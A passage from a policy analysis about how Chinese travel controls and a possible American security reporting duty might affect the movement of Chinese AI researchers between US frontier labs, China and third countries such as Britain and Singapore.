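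*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won't restrict normal activities* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, gives the official reply that the regulation doesn't affect ordinary travel. That may well be true for tourists, but a Chinese citizen at an American frontier lab has more reason to worry because the regulation leaves much to officials' judgment. There is no known case of officials using it against such a researcher.

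### Whether the controls deter returns

China's travel restrictions ought to discourage some researchers from going back, because they make the decision harder to reverse. Until recently a researcher could try a job in Beijing for two years and return to California if it went badly. She may no longer have that choice if the job is important enough for officials to restrict her travel. The people with the best offers in China are also the most likely to face restrictions, and their spouses and children may face them too.

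A move to China looks even less likely when restrictions there are compared with a reporting duty, because a researcher who mainly wants privacy would gain nothing by going. Wei, the invented Chinese citizen on a work visa, might resent telling an American security office about a trip to Shanghai. But if he took a senior job at DeepSeek to avoid doing so, he might have to hand over his passport.

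Someone who mainly resents being singled out could see it differently. The Chinese controls depend on how important a person's work is, whereas a nationality-based rule in America depends on where their friends and family live. Wei might more readily accept strict controls from a government that regards him as an asset than milder ones from an employer that seems to regard him as a risk. A researcher who plans to stay in China for good would also lose less from travel controls.

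Existing data can't show how strong the deterrent is. The Carnegie study and the follow-up of the 2019 sample both stop in 2025, before most of the controls began. A good test would compare the number of researchers returning to restricted companies with the number returning to Chinese universities in fields with no such limits, before and after May 2026. If the controls deter people, the number returning to the companies should fall more than the number returning to the universities.

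The controls could also affect American hiring from China. Bloomberg concluded that ambitious young researchers may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave, according to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). Some may leave before they become important enough to restrict, which would help American labs if the United States let them in. Others who might have moved to the United States later in their careers will no longer be able to.

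### Why a few departures can matter

The number of researchers who go to China is a poor measure of the damage, because a few researchers matter far more than others. Yang Zhilin is the usual example. He graduated from Tsinghua in 2015, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and was lead author of several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and makes Kimi, one of the strongest families of models that anyone can download. China might have gained less if American institutions had lost 50 average researchers instead.

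Senior researchers also carry knowledge that is hard to write down, such as which experiments to avoid because they have already failed, or how to tell when a training run is going wrong. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, of Singapore's RSIS school of international studies, calls this the "tacit layer" and expects elite researchers and founders to keep moving between countries while students and mid-career engineers move less. If Li is right, overall migration could fall a great deal without stopping the few moves that matter most.

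Yang's career still can't show what effect a reporting duty would have. Sheehan and Zhuang don't say why he went back, or suggest that an employer's security rule played any part. He built his company after studying in America, and no American frontier lab lost him as an employee by asking about his contacts. Someone with his ambitions might have founded a company in China even if America had treated him well.

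People also remember Yang because Moonshot succeeded. They rarely hear about returnees whose startups failed, or consider what returnees would have achieved in the United States. In the 2019 sample, two of the ten returnees founded companies, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. With so few founders, even a difference this large could be due to chance.

The American loss also doesn't simply equal China's gain. Many startups in the United States now build products on Kimi and other Chinese models, so they benefit from Yang's work too. American labs also have much better access to advanced chips, as Sheehan and Zhuang point out, and a researcher who moves to China loses that advantage. A lab should still take the risk of losing someone like Yang seriously, but it should estimate that risk from how many such people would leave because of a reporting duty, which can't be inferred from his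 story.

### Britain, Singapore, Canada and the Gulf

The count of ten returnees and three others may understate the share of people driven away by American suspicion who go to third countries. After 2016, some strong Chinese students who turned away from American doctoral programs chose other English-speaking countries rather than China. That pattern may not hold for researchers at frontier labs, because students choose between universities, and few countries outside the United States and China have frontier labs.

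Britain is the clearest exception because of the American-owned labs in London. Its own pool of researchers is small. Digital Science figures cited in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* show that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe combined. Europe as a whole has become a slightly more attractive place for top researchers to work since 2022, according to the Carnegie study, but it keeps only 60% of those who took their first degrees there, compared with 89% for the United States.

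A researcher who moved to an American lab's London office might still be subject to the duty, since the company could apply it to staff everywhere. A nationality-based rule might be difficult to apply there, because British equality law treats nationality as part of race. The company would need a good justification for a rule that burdens Chinese employees more than others.

Between 2022 and 2025, the National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th in Carnegie's ranking of institutions, and Nanyang Technological University from 29th to 16th. For a Chinese-origin researcher, Singapore is close to home and has many Mandarin speakers. But both institutions are universities rather than frontier labs, and the ranking doesn't show how many of their researchers came from the United States.

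Comparable figures for Canada and the Gulf don't seem to exist. Canada has well-known AI research centers in Toronto and Montreal and could be an easy move for someone who wants to stay in North America. The Gulf states have money and are looking for people, as the Saudi royal's attempt to recruit an OpenAI engineer suggests. But one attempt isn't evidence of how many researchers accept such offers. The labs are best placed to find out, because they usually learn where departing employees are going.
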